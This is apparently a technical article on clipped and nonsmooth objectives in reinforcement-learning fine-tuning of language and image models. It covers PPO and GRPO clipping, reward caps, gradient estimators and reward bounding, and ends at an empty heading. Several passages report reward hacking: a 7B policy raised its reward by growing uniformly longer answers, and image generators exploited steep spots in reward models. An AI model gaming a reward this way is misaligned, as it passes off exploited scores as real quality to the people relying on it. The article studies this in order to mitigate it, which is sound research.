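# Nonsmooth and clipped training objectives in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

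## The objective being trained and where its kinks and clips sit

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, when the model can already write fluent text. The model answers a large set of prompts, a second program scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The second program is usually a reward model, which is a network trained on human or AI preferences between answers, or an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with a known solution or runs code against tests.

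The training objective is rarely smooth. Engineers cap the scores, add penalties that start at a threshold, and clip several intermediate quantities to keep training stable. Each of these adds a kink, a jump or a flat region to the objective. The optimiser uses only gradients, so a flat region can stop it from learning from some answers. A cap can also change which model maximises the objective.

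### The loop and the starting objective

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over responses, assigning each possible response y a probability π(y|x) calculated from the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard loop, in which the policy generates a response to a prompt from a dataset, the reward model gives the whole response one score, and the optimiser takes a gradient step. Each episode consists of one prompt and one response.

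Training also uses two frozen copies of the model. The old policy is the copy that generated the current batch of responses, and it is replaced by a newer copy once training on that batch ends. The reference policy is typically the model from before reinforcement learning began. It usually stays fixed for the whole run and is used to measure how far training has drifted. Code for these methods tends to store log-probabilities from both, and Lambert warns readers not to confuse them.

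The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the current policy puts probability on text that the reference policy makes unlikely. If only two responses exist and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, a policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from it. Entropy measures how spread out a policy's own probabilities are, so it needs no reference policy. In this example, entropy falls from 0.69 for the reference policy to 0.33 for the current one, and it would reach zero if the policy always gave the same response.

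Training starts from this objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward and β sets the price of drift. For a given prompt the best policy has an exact form, which Lambert derives by folding the reward into the KL term. Write the objective as −β times the average of log π(y|x) − log[π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]. Divide the expression in square brackets by its sum over all responses, Z(x), and it becomes a probability distribution, π_opt. The objective is then −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_opt:

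π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The intended optimum is the policy that maximises the objective before any clipping, bounding or smoothing. When the KL penalty's coefficient β is positive, this policy keeps some probability on worse responses. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, the intended optimum gives the better one a probability of about 0.88 (odds of e² to 1) at β = 0.5 and about 0.99995 at β = 0.1. Lambert notes that many runs that train reasoning with automatic checkers now switch the KL penalty off. Without the penalty, the intended optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

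### From the objective to a gradient step

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training estimates the gradient from samples. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of expected reward can be estimated by averaging r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) over sampled responses. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the estimate's expected value unchanged and makes it less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, A, which measures how much better a response or token did than the baseline. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

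Generating text is slow, so engineers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy π no longer matches π_old, the policy that generated the responses. The probability ratio ρ = π/π_old corrects for the mismatch. A surrogate objective is the function the optimiser maximises on one batch in place of the true expected reward, and the simplest is the average of ρ · A over the batch. Its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient where ρ = 1 but becomes unreliable as ρ moves away from 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) tested this objective on seven simulated robotics tasks with nothing to keep the policy close to π_old. On a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, it averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far worse than random.

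Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) alternates between sampling a batch and taking several gradient steps on a surrogate objective that clips the probability ratio. It estimates advantages with a critic (or value model), another network that predicts future reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipped ratio but drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

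If two of eight responses to a maths problem are correct and each correct response earns a reward of 1, the mean reward is 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the correct responses and −0.58 for the others. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the group mean a dynamic baseline, since it changes with the policy's success on each prompt.

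### Kinks, jumps and flat regions

A kink is a point where a function is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The absolute value |x| has one at zero, where the slope goes from −1 to 1.

At a jump, the function's value itself changes abruptly. For example, a pass mark of 0.5 gives a function that equals 1 when x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

A flat region is a range of inputs over which the function is constant, so its gradient there is zero. The function min(x, 1) is flat for every x above 1 and has a kink at x = 1, where the flat region begins. Capping a function nearly always produces both a flat region and a kink. The pass-mark function is flat on both sides of its jump.

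A function has no single slope at a kink, so mathematicians use a subgradient instead. For a function that curves upward, such as |x|, a subgradient is the slope of any straight line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. A smooth point has only one such line, while the kink of |x| at x = 0 has one for every slope from −1 to 1. For a function that curves downward, such as min(x, 1), the line must never fall below the graph, so the subgradients at the kink x = 1 are the slopes from 0 to 1.

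### Where these features enter a run

The score can introduce jumps into the objective. A reward model outputs a continuous number, but a checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else jumps between the two values. Length limits add another jump. Engineers cap response length, and reward models score truncated text unpredictably, so the common fix, as Lambert describes it, is to score only responses that end properly and penalize the rest. A difference of one token can then determine whether a response gets a normal score or the penalty.

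GRPO's objective has a flat stretch where all sampled responses get the same score, even without clipping. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all or none of the sampled responses solve a problem, every advantage is zero and only the KL term, if there is one, supplies a gradient. The paper's remedy is to keep a buffer of samples with nonzero advantages and update the model once the buffer holds a full batch. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from prompts on which every sample failed.

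In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) normalise and clip the reward score. They subtract the mean reward, divide by the standard deviation and replace any result outside the interval from −δ to δ with the nearest endpoint. With δ = 0.3, one of the settings they tried, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, scores of 3 and 5 normalise to 0.67 and 2. Both are then clipped to 0.3, which removes the difference in reward between the two responses. They also tried clipping the advantages, one stage later, which had a similar effect in their runs.

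PPO's clip makes the surrogate flat once the probability ratio passes the relevant end of an interval around 1, often 0.8 to 1.2, which removes the incentive to push the ratio further. On the first gradient step of a batch, every ratio equals 1, so the clip has no effect, and a run that takes only one step per batch can omit it. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical model weights, so many systems multiply each token's loss by the ratio between the two probabilities and apply a separate cap to that ratio. Open Instruct, one of the open-source frameworks that Lambert lists, uses a cap of 2.

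Runs that have a critic may clip the value loss too. The original PPO objective used the squared error between the predicted and target values. In the clipped version, which Lambert gives as optional code, the prediction is clipped to within a set distance of its value when the batch was generated, and the loss is the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors. Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 1.0 and the permitted distance is 0.2. If the new prediction is 0.8, the code clips it to 0.7. The clipped loss, half the squared error, is 0.045, and the unclipped loss is 0.02, so the clipped loss applies. Because this loss stays constant as the prediction changes slightly, the critic gets no gradient from that token, although its prediction is still 0.2 below the target. GRPO has no critic, so it has no such flat region.

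The last item is the gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient vector across all the model's weights. If the norm exceeds a limit, the optimiser scales the whole vector down to that length before taking the step. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction. One run can use nearly everything on this list. PPO-max, the recipe that Zheng and colleagues settled on, clips normalised rewards, the value loss and the gradient norm in addition to PPO's ratio clip.

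### Clipping an objective and clipping a gradient

Unlike the other clips, the gradient-norm limit doesn't change the function being maximised. For example, −(x − 3)² has its maximum at x = 3. If its value is capped at −1, every x from 2 to 4 attains the maximum, and small gradient steps from x = 0 stop near 2, where the flat region begins. If the gradient is limited to 1 instead, the first step from x = 0 is a sixth of its usual size, because the true gradient there is 6, but the steps still lead to x = 3.

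That separation holds for exact gradients, but training uses noisy gradients from small batches, and shortening only the long ones can shift their average. If half the batches give a gradient of 3 and half give −1, the average is 1 and the objective still slopes upward. Limiting the length to 1 changes these gradients to 1 and −1, which cancel. So gradient clipping doesn't change the objective, but it can affect where a noisy run settles if the limit acts often and mostly on gradients pointing in one direction.

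### What "distorting the optimum" can mean

Claims that clipping distorts the optimum conflate at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A clip may move the batch optimum, the policy that maximises the surrogate objective on a single batch. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as an outer cycle of data collection around an inner optimisation loop, and the batch optimum belongs to the inner loop. In the earlier example, the two responses have old probabilities of 0.5 each. If the better one has an advantage of 1, the other has −1, and there is no KL penalty, the unclipped surrogate is highest when the better response has probability 1. With ratios clipped at 0.8 and 1.2, the surrogate stops rising once that probability reaches 0.6, and small gradient steps stop there.

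Or it may mean that the clip changes the policy that repeated updates converge to. In the same example, the next batch starts from 0.6, and the clip now permits 0.72, then 0.864, then 1. After four batches, training reaches the policy that maximises the unclipped surrogate, so here the clip slows training without changing the final policy. The example assumes exact advantages and only two responses, and neither assumption holds in real runs. A cap on the reward can change the final policy even in this ideal case. If the cap gives two responses the same reward, it does so in every batch, and the formula for π_opt then keeps them in the same proportions as in the reference policy, however long training runs.

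Even without clipping, the policy can depart from what people wanted because the reward itself is wrong. Zheng and colleagues found test cases in which their reward model scored the worse answer higher. When the prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, a response that confidently and wrongly described it as a kind of porridge scored higher than one that requested more details. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a plain version of PPO, the training loss converged and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in the answers. The policy's responses had become uniformly longer. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward function while real quality stalls or falls.

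A perfectly smooth objective would have the same problem, since the optimiser would only reach the wrong target more exactly. When the target is wrong, moving away from the intended optimum is not always a loss. If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, a cap that stops the policy from being optimised towards them may leave it closer to what people wanted.

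## How the gradient passes a kink, a jump or a flat region

The effect of a jump or a flat region in the reward depends on how the training method estimates its gradient. PPO and GRPO never differentiate the reward, so a checker that awards 0 or 1 causes them no special difficulty. Many methods for tuning image generators do differentiate the reward, so they get no signal from a jump.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient

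The estimate that PPO and GRPO build on, the average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) over sampled responses, is called the score-function gradient. It needs no derivative of the reward, because a change in the model's weights changes the probabilities but leaves the reward of any given response alone. With sums over all responses to one prompt:

∇E[r] = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)

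The reward enters as a plain number, and it can come from a neural network, a unit test or a person.

Sampling also smooths the reward. If the outputs are continuous, expected reward is an average of r over a neighbourhood of outputs, and that average varies gradually as the policy changes, even where r jumps. Replacing a function by its average over random perturbations is called randomized smoothing. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) proved in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that with Gaussian noise the score-function estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, even when the reward and the simulated physics contain jumps.

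The pathwise gradient differentiates the reward itself. It treats the output as a fixed function of the parameters and a separate random number, for example a = t + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The derivative of the reward r(t + σε) with respect to t is the reward's slope at the sampled output. This requires a differentiable reward and an output that can change by tiny amounts, as pixel values can but sampled tokens can't. Methods that tune image generators this way pass the generated image through a reward model and backpropagate the score through the pixels to the generator's weights.

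### One example worked through

Suppose the action is Gaussian with mean t = −1 and standard deviation σ = 1, and the reward is 1 if the action is at least zero and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability that the action is at least zero, about 0.159. Its slope with respect to t is the action's probability density at zero, about 0.242.

The score-function estimate multiplies each sample's reward by ε, which is the derivative of the log-probability when σ = 1. Samples with ε below 1 contribute nothing, the rest contribute ε, and the average is 0.242. The pathwise estimate averages the slope of the reward at each sample. That slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the estimate is always 0. More samples don't help, and because every sample gives the same value, the estimate looks perfectly precise.

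With the kinked reward max(0, a), both methods work. The slope is 1 for positive actions and 0 for negative ones, so the pathwise average is the probability of a positive action, 0.159. The score-function method has the same average, but its variance per sample is 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the pathwise method, so it needs nearly three times as many samples for equal precision.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp corrects the pathwise gradient only on average. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 around zero, the slope on the ramp is 100 and about 0.24% of samples land there, so the pathwise average is now correct at 0.242. But a batch of 100 samples has a 78% chance of missing the ramp altogether, in which case its estimated gradient and sample variance are both zero. The estimator is unbiased in theory, but most batches of this size give the same wrong answer as they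 would at a true jump, which Suh and colleagues call "empirical bias".

| Reward | True gradient | Average pathwise estimate | Pathwise variance per sample | Score-function variance per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from 0 to 1 at zero | 0.242 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Ramp of width 0.01 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 24 | 0.34 |
| max(0, a) | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

### When averaging moves the optimum

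Smoothing can also change which policy is best. If the reward rises with slope +1 for actions below zero and falls with slope −3 above zero, it peaks at zero. A Gaussian policy with a fixed spread can't put all its actions at the peak, and an overshoot loses three times as much reward as an equal undershoot, so the best mean is below zero.

The gradient of expected reward is P(a < 0) − 3 · P(a > 0). It is zero when a quarter of the actions are positive, which happens when the mean is −0.674σ. Expected reward there is −1.27σ, compared with −1.60σ for a mean of zero. Both gradient methods find this point, which is the best mean for a policy that has to keep its noise. With σ = 0.1, the mean is only 0.067 below zero, and this shift vanishes as σ shrinks to zero.

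An unrestricted policy over discrete responses has no such shift, because it can give each response any probability and so favour the best one without also favouring a bad neighbour. In the formula for the intended optimum, each response's probability depends only on its own reference probability and reward, apart from the shared normalising constant. A real language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so raising the probability of one response can also raise the probability of similar ones, and a milder version of the shift may occur in practice.

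### What happens exactly at a corner

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule one operation at a time, has to return a single slope there. PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0, although any slope from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient.

A network's loss curves both upward and downward, so a definition based on lines that stay on one side of the graph no longer works. The usual replacement is the Clarke subdifferential, which consists of the limits of the gradients at smooth points approaching the kink and every weighted average of those limits. For the ReLU, this again gives the slopes from 0 to 1.

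Automatic differentiation can return a number outside even this set. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 the software uses a slope of 0 for each ReLU and returns 0 for the whole expression. *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) explains that the chain rule for Clarke subdifferentials holds only as an inclusion. Combining subgradients of the parts gives a set that contains every correct value but can also contain wrong ones. In this example the set runs from 0 to 2, and only 1 is correct.

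The error occurs at a single point, and in theory, such errors seem to do little damage. Davis, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* that if a function is locally Lipschitz and semialgebraic, every limit point of stochastic gradient descent with a subgradient in place of the gradient is first-order stationary, meaning that zero is one of the subgradients there. A function is locally Lipschitz if its slope stays bounded in any small region, and semialgebraic if a finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities describes its graph. ReLUs, clips, maxima and minima are all semialgebraic. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) sets out the same kind of guarantee for the wider class of "tame" functions, which can include the exponentials and logarithms that language models use.

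Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels later extended the theory to the values that automatic differentiation returns. For tame functions, those values differ from the true gradient only on a set of points with zero volume, and training still converges to points that are stationary in a slightly looser sense.

These theorems only loosely describe a typical fine-tuning run. They assume one fixed objective, bounded weights and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, whereas PPO builds a new surrogate for every batch and engineers usually pair it with the Adam optimiser. *Convergence of a Stochastic Subgradient Method with Averaging* (2019) points out that the expected loss of a ReLU network can also fall outside the class of functions that such proofs cover, because averaging over a continuous range of data need not preserve the required structure. This matters less for text, because expected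 reward is a finite sum when the set of prompts is finite and length is capped.

### Why flat regions and steep spots matter more

A stationary point can be a poor solution. Davis and colleagues list (1 − max(x, 0))² among the simple functions that earlier theory did not cover. Its minimum is 0, at x = 1. For every negative x, it equals 1 and its gradient is zero. Gradient descent that starts at x = −2 therefore stays there, which is consistent with the theorem because every negative x is a stationary point.

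Small networks show the same pattern. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* (2018) analyses networks with one hidden layer and finds that, at a critical point, every hidden unit outputs zero for any training example that still has a positive loss. Critical points with positive loss therefore lie in flat regions where the units have switched off for those examples, and the paper's experiments confirm that stochastic gradient descent can get stuck there.

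A kink occupies no volume, so a wrong choice of slope there almost never affects a step. A flat region can take up much of the space, and the gradient gives no direction inside it. A steep region is small, but the few samples that land in it contribute most of the gradient, so a batch either misses them or produces a huge step.

Random sampling helps with a flat region only if some samples land outside it. In the Gaussian example with the jump, a mean of −1 gives about one success in six samples, but a mean of −5 gives about one in 3.5 million. The smoothed objective still slopes upward at −5, but a batch of practical size will almost always contain no successes, which makes the score-function estimate zero. The same thing happens in GRPO when every sampled answer to a hard problem fails.

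Suh and colleagues compared pathwise and score-function gradients on simulated physical tasks, where collisions and friction create jumps. One task was to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. Pathwise gradient descent stalled on a flat stretch, while the score-function gradient found the best throw. Another was to hit a pivoting bar with a ball and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The pathwise method kept increasing the transfer until the ball missed the bar, and it never recovered. The score-function method stopped at a safer hit because some of its samples had already missed.

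Contact stiffness also affected which gradient worked better. When two blocks pushed each other through a soft spring, training was faster with the pathwise gradient, but when the spring was 100 times stiffer, it was faster with the score-function gradient. The steepness of the physics affects pathwise variance, but it doesn't enter the paper's bound on score-function variance, which grows with the number of time steps and action dimensions. This explains part of the result.

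The same paper proposes mixing the two estimates. The mixture gives more weight to whichever has the lower variance in the batch, but limits the pathwise share when the estimates disagree by more than a chosen tolerance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran the experiments and found that this tolerance needed retuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. Their replacement for it tests whether the gradients vary as much as the function values imply they should, and uses only the score-function estimate if they vary too little. One setting worked on all the tasks with deliberate jumps.

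Onoda and colleagues also tested standard robotics benchmarks, in which simulated robots walk and hop. They raised contact stiffness to 10 and 50 times the usual values, which should have made the bias worse, but detecting jumps still brought no advantage over plain variance weighting. The best results came from setting the weights separately for each time step and action dimension. Bias from jumps seems to cause real failures in tasks built around a jump, but noise seems to be the larger problem in at least some ordinary tasks.

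### Backpropagating through a sharp reward model

A neural reward model is usually continuous, so strict jumps are rare, but it can still have steep spots. Image classifiers can change their output sharply after pixel changes that no person would notice, and a reward model for images can have the same weakness. A generator that follows the reward model's gradient then moves in the directions where such changes raise the reward most.

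Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested whether making the reward less steep reduces this form of reward hacking. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over a series of denoising steps, and the methods they studied backpropagate the reward through some of those steps. Their flattened reward for an image x is the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of it:

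r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), taken over all changes δ shorter than ρ

"Flattened" here means less steep, not constant. Searching the whole neighbourhood would take a lot of computation, so the method takes one step of length ρ against the reward's gradient and evaluates the reward there. Where the reward is roughly linear, the result is about r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so a high score on a steep slope counts for less than the same score on a gentle one. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward and computes the training gradient at the shifted weights. The reward model needs no retraining.

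Kim and Sim tracked one run for evidence that steepness and hacking go together. The run trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward model called HPSv2. They measured sharpness as the drop in reward after the one-step change, and its correlation with the scores of two other preference models was −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because sharpness and image quality both drift during training, which gives measurements from a single run a shared trend, and because the quality measures are themselves reward models.

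Fine-tuning with DRaFT, which here backpropagates through only the last denoising step, raised the HPSv2.1 score on the DrawBench test prompts from 24.02 to 25.59 but lowered PickScore from 21.02 to 20.96. The model was trained on HPSv2.1, and PickScore is an independent measure, so this is a mild sign of reward hacking. With flattening, both scores rose, to 26.67 and 21.12.

On a second set of prompts, Kim and Sim separated the two parts of the method:

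| DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flattening | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| Change to the image only | 27.30 | 20.82 | 0.182 |
| Change to the weights only | 27.83 | 20.78 | 0.157 |
| Both | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |

Flattening raised even the score that the generator was training on. If it had only limited the generator's optimization, that score should have fallen, so some of the original gradient probably pointed in directions that didn't improve even the reward model's own score. The gains on the independent scores are small, though, and the paper calls its human comparison, which had 17 raters, too small for firm conclusions. The experiments cover only pathwise training of image generators. A language-model run that uses the score-function gradient never follows the reward model's slope, although the model can still learn to produce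 responses that the reward model overrates.

### Training through a learned stand-in

Another way to handle a reward that is hard to differentiate is to train a network to approximate it, then differentiate the network. The approximation doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, and a smoother, less accurate one can give better gradients.

Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2024) showed this in *PWM* with a version of the ball-and-wall problem in which the ball sticks to the wall. They fitted two small networks to the true objective and ran gradient descent on each from the same starting angle. One network used ReLUs and the other used SimNorm, which splits a layer's output into groups and turns each group into positive numbers that sum to 1. The optimality gap is how far the final solution fell short of the best possible one.

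| Objective used for gradient descent | Model error | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The ReLU network fitted the function better but introduced a false local minimum where gradient descent stopped. The broad shape of the fitted curve caused this, not the corners of individual ReLUs. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a simulated four-legged robot through learned models of its physics. A ReLU model had the lowest prediction error, and its policy improved fastest at first but levelled off below the policies trained through smoother models. That comparison used one robot and five random seeds, and SimNorm does more to a network than remove corners, so the result doesn't show that smoothness itself made the difference.

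Stand-in rewards are especially useful when sampling has too little randomness for the score-function gradient to work well. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators compressed from dozens of denoising steps to two. Such a generator starts from random noise, takes one step, adds fresh noise and takes a final step with no randomness. Once the starting noise is fixed, the noise added between the steps is the only source of variety, so the samples look much alike. The final step also has no probabilities for the score-function formula to differentiate, so half of the generation process gets no direct training signal. Because two steps replace dozens, a small change in the noisy intermediate image can greatly change the final image and its reward.

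LaSRO trains a surrogate reward on pairs of generated images to give a higher score to whichever image the real reward ranks higher. The real reward can be anything, including a yes-or-no answer from another model. The surrogate works on the generator's compressed internal representation of the image, which saves memory. LaSRO then tunes the generator by backpropagating through the surrogate, and keeps retraining the surrogate as the generator's images change.

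Jia and colleagues used the ImageReward model as the target. Tuning with LaSRO raised a two-step generator's score from 0.781 to 0.998, while the best of three competing reinforcement learning methods reached 0.836. Because ImageReward was used for both training and evaluation, these figures show that LaSRO optimises a reward well, not that people prefer the images. Jia and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by a separate measure of image fidelity, which guards against the worst reward hacking. ImageReward is a neural network, so they could also try using its own gradient, but the surrogate did better. This agrees with the results on sharp reward models, which also show that the exact gradient of a learned reward isn't always the most useful one.

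### Spreading a reward over time

Besides averaging over outputs, an engineer can smooth rewards over time. When a task has many steps and only a few give a reward, each reward can be spread over neighbouring steps. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) does this for agents that learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and plan with it. Such a model often learns not to predict rare rewards. If the true reward is 1 at step 10, predicting it at step 11 gives a total squared error of 2, while predicting no reward gives an error of 1. Spreading the reward over several steps makes the error for a slightly mistimed prediction smaller than the error for predicting no reward.

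Smoothing rewards over time improved results on three robot tasks with occasional large rewards. In Crafter, a survival game, two of the three smoothing rules made the agent perform worse than no smoothing, even though the model predicted rewards better for 15 of 19 achievements. Those two rules spread each reward backward as well as forward in time, so the model had to predict rewards before the agent earned them, and it began to predict rewards that never came.

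Spreading rewards only forward also has better theoretical support. Lee and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same if each smoothed reward depends only on current and past rewards, the weights sum to 1, the formula corrects for discounting, and the policy's state includes the history. They write the smoothed reward as the original plus γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function of the state. Over an episode, the extra terms cancel except for the values at the start and end. This argument doesn't apply when smoothing uses future rewards, because the smoothed reward at a given moment then depends on what the policy does next.

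The cancellation leaves the optimum unchanged only if Φ is zero at the end of the episode, which fails when part of a reward has not yet been delivered. Suppose the smoothing delivers half of each reward immediately and half one step later, with no discounting. A policy that earns 1 in the middle of the episode receives all of it, while one that earns 1.5 on the last step receives only 0.75, so the worse policy gets the higher smoothed return. Adding enough zero-reward steps after the episode, during which the policy can't act, allows the remaining rewards to be delivered and restores the original ranking.

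In standard language-model fine-tuning, the whole reward arrives at the end of the response, where forward smoothing loses part of it. Every response would lose the same fraction, so their ranking wouldn't change, but the KL penalty would be larger relative to the reward. Smoothing over time makes more sense for agents that collect rewards at several points in a long task.

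## Bounding a learned reward

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher, and nothing in that training limits how high a score can go. Many training runs therefore cap or compress the score before the optimiser uses it.

### Why engineers limit the score

One reason to bound a learned reward is to protect the critic, the network that predicts future reward in PPO. The critic trains on squared error, so a single extreme score can dominate its loss. Suppose 99 responses score 1 and one scores 50. The constant prediction with the lowest squared error is 1.49, which gives each of the 99 ordinary responses an advantage of −0.49. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that such critic errors carry over into the advantages and make policy updates too large.

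They also prove that if every per-token reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Their runs use γ = 0.999, which makes the bound one million, too loose to explain much. A simpler calculation gives a more useful bound. If the reward is between 0 and 1 and arrives once, at the end of the response, its variance is at most 0.25, leaving aside the KL penalty.

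The other reason is that very high scores are often mistakes. Reward models are usually built on the assumption that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. Fu and colleagues compared this predicted preference for the policy's response over a reference response with the judgments of a separate language model. The two rose together until the predicted preference reached about 0.8, then the relationship weakened. A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above that of the reference response, and a policy in training soon exceeds that.

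### Five transformations and their slopes

In the table below, c is a fixed number, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, r_min and r_max are the running minimum and maximum, and r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy to the same prompt.

| Transformation | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, c) | 1 below c, 0 above it |
| Running clip | r, limited to the interval from μ − s to μ + s | 1 inside the interval, 0 on both sides |
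| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | The same at every score, but smaller as the range grows |
| Centred sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 0.25 at r_ref, shrinking towards 0 in both directions |
| Centred log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | Near 1 for low scores, 0.5 at r_ref, shrinking towards 0 for high scores |

In PPO and GRPO, a slope of zero means that responses with different scores earn the same reward, but it doesn't block the gradient. The sigmoid's slope approaches zero gradually, falling to 0.105 at two points above the reference score and 0.0025 at six points above it.

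The ceiling and the log-sigmoid both limit high scores but not low ones. A response 20 points below the reference still gets a log-sigmoid reward of about −20. Zihao Wang and colleagues proposed the log-sigmoid transformation in 2024 for runs that combine several rewards, where the steep lower end is useful. The summed reward is the logarithm of the product of the predicted preferences, so one serious failure outweighs a success elsewhere. If the predicted preferences on two criteria are 0.99 and 0.01, their logarithms add up to −4.6, while two values of 0.5 give −1.4.

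### How a bound changes the intended optimum

Let f(r) be the transformed reward. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty holds for any reward, so f(r) takes the place of r:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(f(r(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 6, and β = 1. Without a bound, the weights before normalising are 0.90, 0.09 · e² = 0.665 and 0.01 · e⁶ = 4.034. They sum to 5.599, so C, the rarest response under the reference policy, gets a probability of 0.720. If the reward is capped at 2, C's weight falls to 0.01 · e² = 0.074.

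| Reward used (β = 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Score without a bound | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 |
| Ceiling of 2 | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 |
| Min-max, range 0 to 6 | 0.855 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| Sigmoid, r_ref = 0 | 0.859 | 0.126 | 0.016 |
| Log-sigmoid, r_ref = 0 | 0.834 | 0.147 | 0.018 |

The ceiling gives B and C equal rewards, so they keep their 9-to-1 ratio from the reference policy. The last three rows stay close to the reference policy mostly because their transformations shrink the differences between rewards while β stays the same. Min-max scaling with a fixed range has no other effect, so dividing every score by 6 gives the same optimum as multiplying β by 6. The sigmoid also changes the relative spacing between scores, which becomes visible when β is lowered to offset the smaller differences. At β = 0.25, the sigmoid gives probabilities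 of 0.649, 0.298 and 0.053, close to the result of the ceiling.

Whether the ceiling helps depends on whether C's score of 6 is correct. If C is worth 0 and the other two scores are right, the average quality of the policy's answers is 0.24 without the ceiling and 0.81 with it. If C is worth 6, the averages are 4.56 and 1.08, so the ceiling prevents most of the possible gain. Judged by average quality alone, the ceiling is the better choice if the chance that the 6 is right is below about 14%. If C is worth −6 rather than 0 when its score is wrong, that threshold rises to about 57%. A ceiling therefore suits a reward model whose high scores are unreliable, or a task where overrated answers do harm. It is a poor choice for a dependable checker that correctly gives high scores to rare, excellent answers.

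### Caps and chance

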